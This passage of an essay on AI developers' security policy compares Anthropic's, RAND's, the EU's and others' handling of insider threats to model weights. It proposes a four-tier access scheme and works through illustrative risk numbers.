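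Anthropic kept the wording on insiders in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. By then, it had defined the highest threshold more precisely. A developer reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees, or expects to see, AI double the pace of progress. Because an expectation is enough, the advice on insiders can apply before the doubling happens.

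thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the attention to insiders but described the document as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also asked who would decide whether a company's safety argument was strong enough, since in practice Anthropic would judge its own.

Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument along these lines and delay development until it has one. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall protection if all of them can make such arguments. Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weaker safety measures, which thezvi considers the most likely situation. For its existing models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, whose scope still excluded sophisticated insiders in February 2026.

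### Google, OpenAI and the European Union

Other frameworks use access mainly to decide whom to vet, as Google does with its background checks, or whom to admit. OpenAI's published security controls include limiting access to what people need for their jobs.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. This group resembles Anthropic's "sophisticated" insiders, since both include people who don't have access yet but could get it. The EU code calls for extra scrutiny of these people, whereas Anthropic's 2025 standard doesn't promise protection against them.

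A company can't use these rules to determine how skilled an attacker it should expect. A background check may reveal debts or a false identity, but not what someone will be able to do with next year's models.

### Does RAND's grouping cover a skilled insider?

SL3 combines RAND's measures against syndicates with its measures against insiders. This combination works against a skilled insider whenever an attack depends on skill alone or access alone. For example, a measure that stops a syndicate from exploiting a software flaw should also stop an employee who tries to exploit it with an AI agent.

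The combination can fail when an attack depends on both access and skill. Suppose a company protects its weights with two independent layers, one based on permissions and one on technical barriers. An ordinary insider usually gets through the permissions layer, and a syndicate usually gets through the technical one.

| Attacker | Gets through permissions | Gets through technical barriers | Gets through both |
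|---|---|---|---|
| Insider without hacking skill | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Syndicate without inside access | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Insider with expert help | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A company that tested its defences separately against an ordinary insider and a syndicate would find that it stopped 91% of attempts by each, but it would stop only 19% of attempts by an insider with expert help.

RAND's feasibility scores have the same weakness, because each OC3 score reflects only the most capable actor in the class. If a method requires both access and skill, the insider and the syndicate could each have a low score, and the OC3 score would then be low too. RAND's experts also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, so their scores don't show how well an SL3 company would resist any attacker.

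RAND used the scores to help assign measures to security levels. It placed each measure at the lowest level where some attacker could feasibly use the method that measure guards against. It then revised the lists with its experts, so a gap in the scores doesn't necessarily mean a gap in the recommended defences.

RAND's advice to expect "unexpected access or capabilities" at SL3 partly protects against this problem, because a security team that took it seriously would plan for an employee with unexpected capabilities. RAND also recommends that SL3 companies hire an elite outside team to attack their systems, give it access to designs and code, and have it test insider threats. Those testers would have both skill and inside knowledge, so a company that did all this would prepare for something close to the missing attacker.

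A company can announce that it has reached SL3 without saying which attackers its tests simulated. RAND defines each attacker class as having all the capabilities of the classes below it, so OC4, which covers state operations, is the first class that clearly combines a syndicate's skill with an insider's access. Requiring full SL4 security to address that combination would be excessive, because SL4 includes protection against eavesdropping on the signals that computers give off, which an employee with a chatbot is unlikely to attempt.

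RAND encourages companies to adapt their defences when the attackers they worry about don't fit its classes. For an insider with expert help, a company could keep the SL3 controls and add the few SL4 measures that work regardless of what the insider knows, such as hardware limits on outgoing data. In the example, a third layer that stopped 90% of attempts, whatever the attacker's skill, would reduce the skilled insider's chance of success from 81% to about 8%.

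### A scheme with four access tiers

A developer could sort insiders into four tiers by their access, instead of dividing them into ordinary and sophisticated. It would assume that insiders in every tier have expert skills, and choose controls that could still stop them.

| Tier | Typical members | Controls that don't rely on a lack of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No technical access | Office, legal and sales staff; many contractors | Research systems that reject connections from office and contractor networks; decoy files |
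| 2. General code access | Engineers, and researchers who use models through restricted interfaces | Regular attacks on the barriers by the company's own testers; randomly assigned code reviewers; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 3. Time-limited access to weights | Anyone who has this access or can request it | Randomly assigned approvers; permissions that expire; live monitoring; hardware limits on outgoing data |
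| 4. Control of the security systems | Administrators of approvals, logs and data limits; executives who can overrule them | No single person in control of two layers; a delay before changes take effect; copies of logs that administrators can't edit |

Much of this scheme resembles Anthropic's October 2024 plans for clearance levels, permissions for each role, and research tools that give no direct access to the weights. The main difference is that this scheme doesn't assume tier 1 insiders have little skill. A company that made that assumption might leave a weak barrier between its office network and its research systems. Under this scheme, its testers would attack that barrier with the strongest AI agent available.

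#### Who belongs in each tier

People belong in the highest tier they can reach with their own permissions or by asking for more. The same rule applies to contractors and cloud providers' staff, whoever employs them. A few cases need more care:

- **Executives.** A chief executive may have no login to the approval system but may be able to order an administrator to change it. This authority is a kind of access, so the chief executive belongs in tier 4.
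- **Users of AI agents.** If an employee can use an agent as a confused deputy, the agent's permissions determine the employee's tier.
- **Security analysts.** Someone who knows exactly which actions raise an alert has an advantage that no chatbot can supply. Private monitoring rules should therefore count as tier 4 information, even for someone who can't change them.

People can get more access than their assigned tier allows. For example, a company would probably have put the data-labelling contractors who reached Mythos Preview in tier 1. To find such gaps, testers could start with an ordinary account from each tier and try to get the next tier's access. If they succeed, the company should treat everyone in the lower tier as having the higher tier's access until it fixes the problem.

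"Expert" also needs a definition that the company can test. A reasonable one is an experienced penetration tester with a leading AI agent and several months to prepare. As models improve, the testers would use newer agents, but the tiers wouldn't have to change.

#### Deciding which boundary to strengthen

Sorting people by access also helps a company decide where to spend money. Suppose the company with 2,000 staff has the tiers below, and one person in 1,000 is malicious. An insider with expert help has a 20% chance of crossing each boundary on the way from tier 1 to tier 3. People in tiers 3 and 4 can already reach the weights. All the numbers are invented, and the table ignores controls on copying.

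| Tier | Staff | Chance that a malicious member reaches the weights | Expected number of malicious staff who reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 4% | 0.056 |
| 2 | 500 | 20% | 0.100 |
| 3 | 80 | 100% | 0.080 |
| 4 | 20 | 100% | 0.020 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 0.256 |

Each person in tier 2 is a fifth as likely as someone in tier 3 to be a malicious insider who reaches the weights, but tier 2 contributes more risk because it has many more people. If the company halved the chance of crossing from tier 2 to tier 3, total risk would fall by 30%, since this would also stop some people from tier 1. Moving half the people in tier 3 down to tier 2 would reduce total risk by only about 12%.

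If the company instead had 500 people in tier 3, moving half of them to tier 2 would achieve more than strengthening the boundary. A company that sorted staff by skill couldn't make this comparison, because it wouldn't reliably know how many skilled people were close to the weights.

### Would it cost too much?

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government insider programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. Her warning is credible because she co-leads a group that wants to make SL5 possible, so she has no reason to exaggerate the cost of security. She also thought government clearances took too long for AI companies, given their need to keep innovating at a competitive pace.

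A company can assume expert skill in every tier without applying its strictest rules to all of them. In the example, only the 100 people in tiers 3 and 4 would need approvals for weight access or changes to the security systems. For the other 1,900, the security team would do most of the extra work, testing the boundaries and repairing them. In 2025, Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 standard would require roughly 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At the example company, that would be 100 to 200 people, before any additions for the tier scheme.

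Tier 4 could be the most expensive tier per person. If nobody may control two layers, a small company can't rely on one trusted administrator who understands everything. It needs more people with rare expertise, and repairs take longer when those people have to coordinate.

Thiergart's objection is strongest for research know-how. She pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be a few lines of code, so a tier 2 engineer might see one on an ordinary day. Protecting such secrets would mean dividing tier 2 into many small groups, and researchers would lose much of the benefit of learning from one another. A company could reasonably use the four tiers for weights and divide access among small groups only for its most valuable research.

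### Doesn't skill still matter at the top?

Attackers still differ in skill even when they all have AI help, and a few people can find flaws that no current model finds. Someone might argue that a company should therefore watch its best hackers more closely than other people with the same access.

Defining tiers by skill would be useful if a company could reliably identify its skilled insiders. It knows who works as a security engineer, but it may not know that an accountant competes in hacking contests. It would also have to revise any ranking of staff by skill whenever a better AI model came out. Overestimating insiders' skill wastes some money on controls, but underestimating it may lead the company to lose its model weights, which it can't get back.

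Much of the danger that senior technical staff pose also comes from their access rather than their skill. An administrator who can silence an alert is in tier 4 because of that power, regardless of programming talent. Two administrators with the same powers should face the same controls even if their skills differ, since either could ask an AI model for help.

State backing is the exception, and a company could say separately, for each tier, whether it plans to stop insiders who have it. It might promise to stop a tier 2 engineer who acts alone but admit that it can't yet stop one backed by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's May 2025 footnote already separates "sophisticated" from "state-compromised" insiders, and that distinction is worth keeping.

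### Access lists go out of date

People change jobs and keep their old permissions. Suppose 100 people need access to the weights, five a month move to other work, and the company takes six months to remove their access. At any time, about 30 people who no longer need access still have it. If permissions expire after a week unless someone renews them, that number falls to about one.

The company should therefore calculate tiers automatically from what each account can do, instead of keeping a list of job titles. The calculation also has to include every copy of the weights. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. Anyone who can open such a laptop is effectively in tier 3, even if the official system assigns them a different tier.

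A developer could also report how many people are in each tier, including those who can request access. This would answer Greenblatt's question about how many employees an exclusion covers. It would also discourage a company from narrowing its promise by giving more people the right to request access.

If publishing the figures would help attackers, outside reviewers could check them in confidence. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, external reviewers receive its risk reports redacted only as needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. They could confirm whether the excluded group is 5% of the staff or half of it without publishing the exact number.
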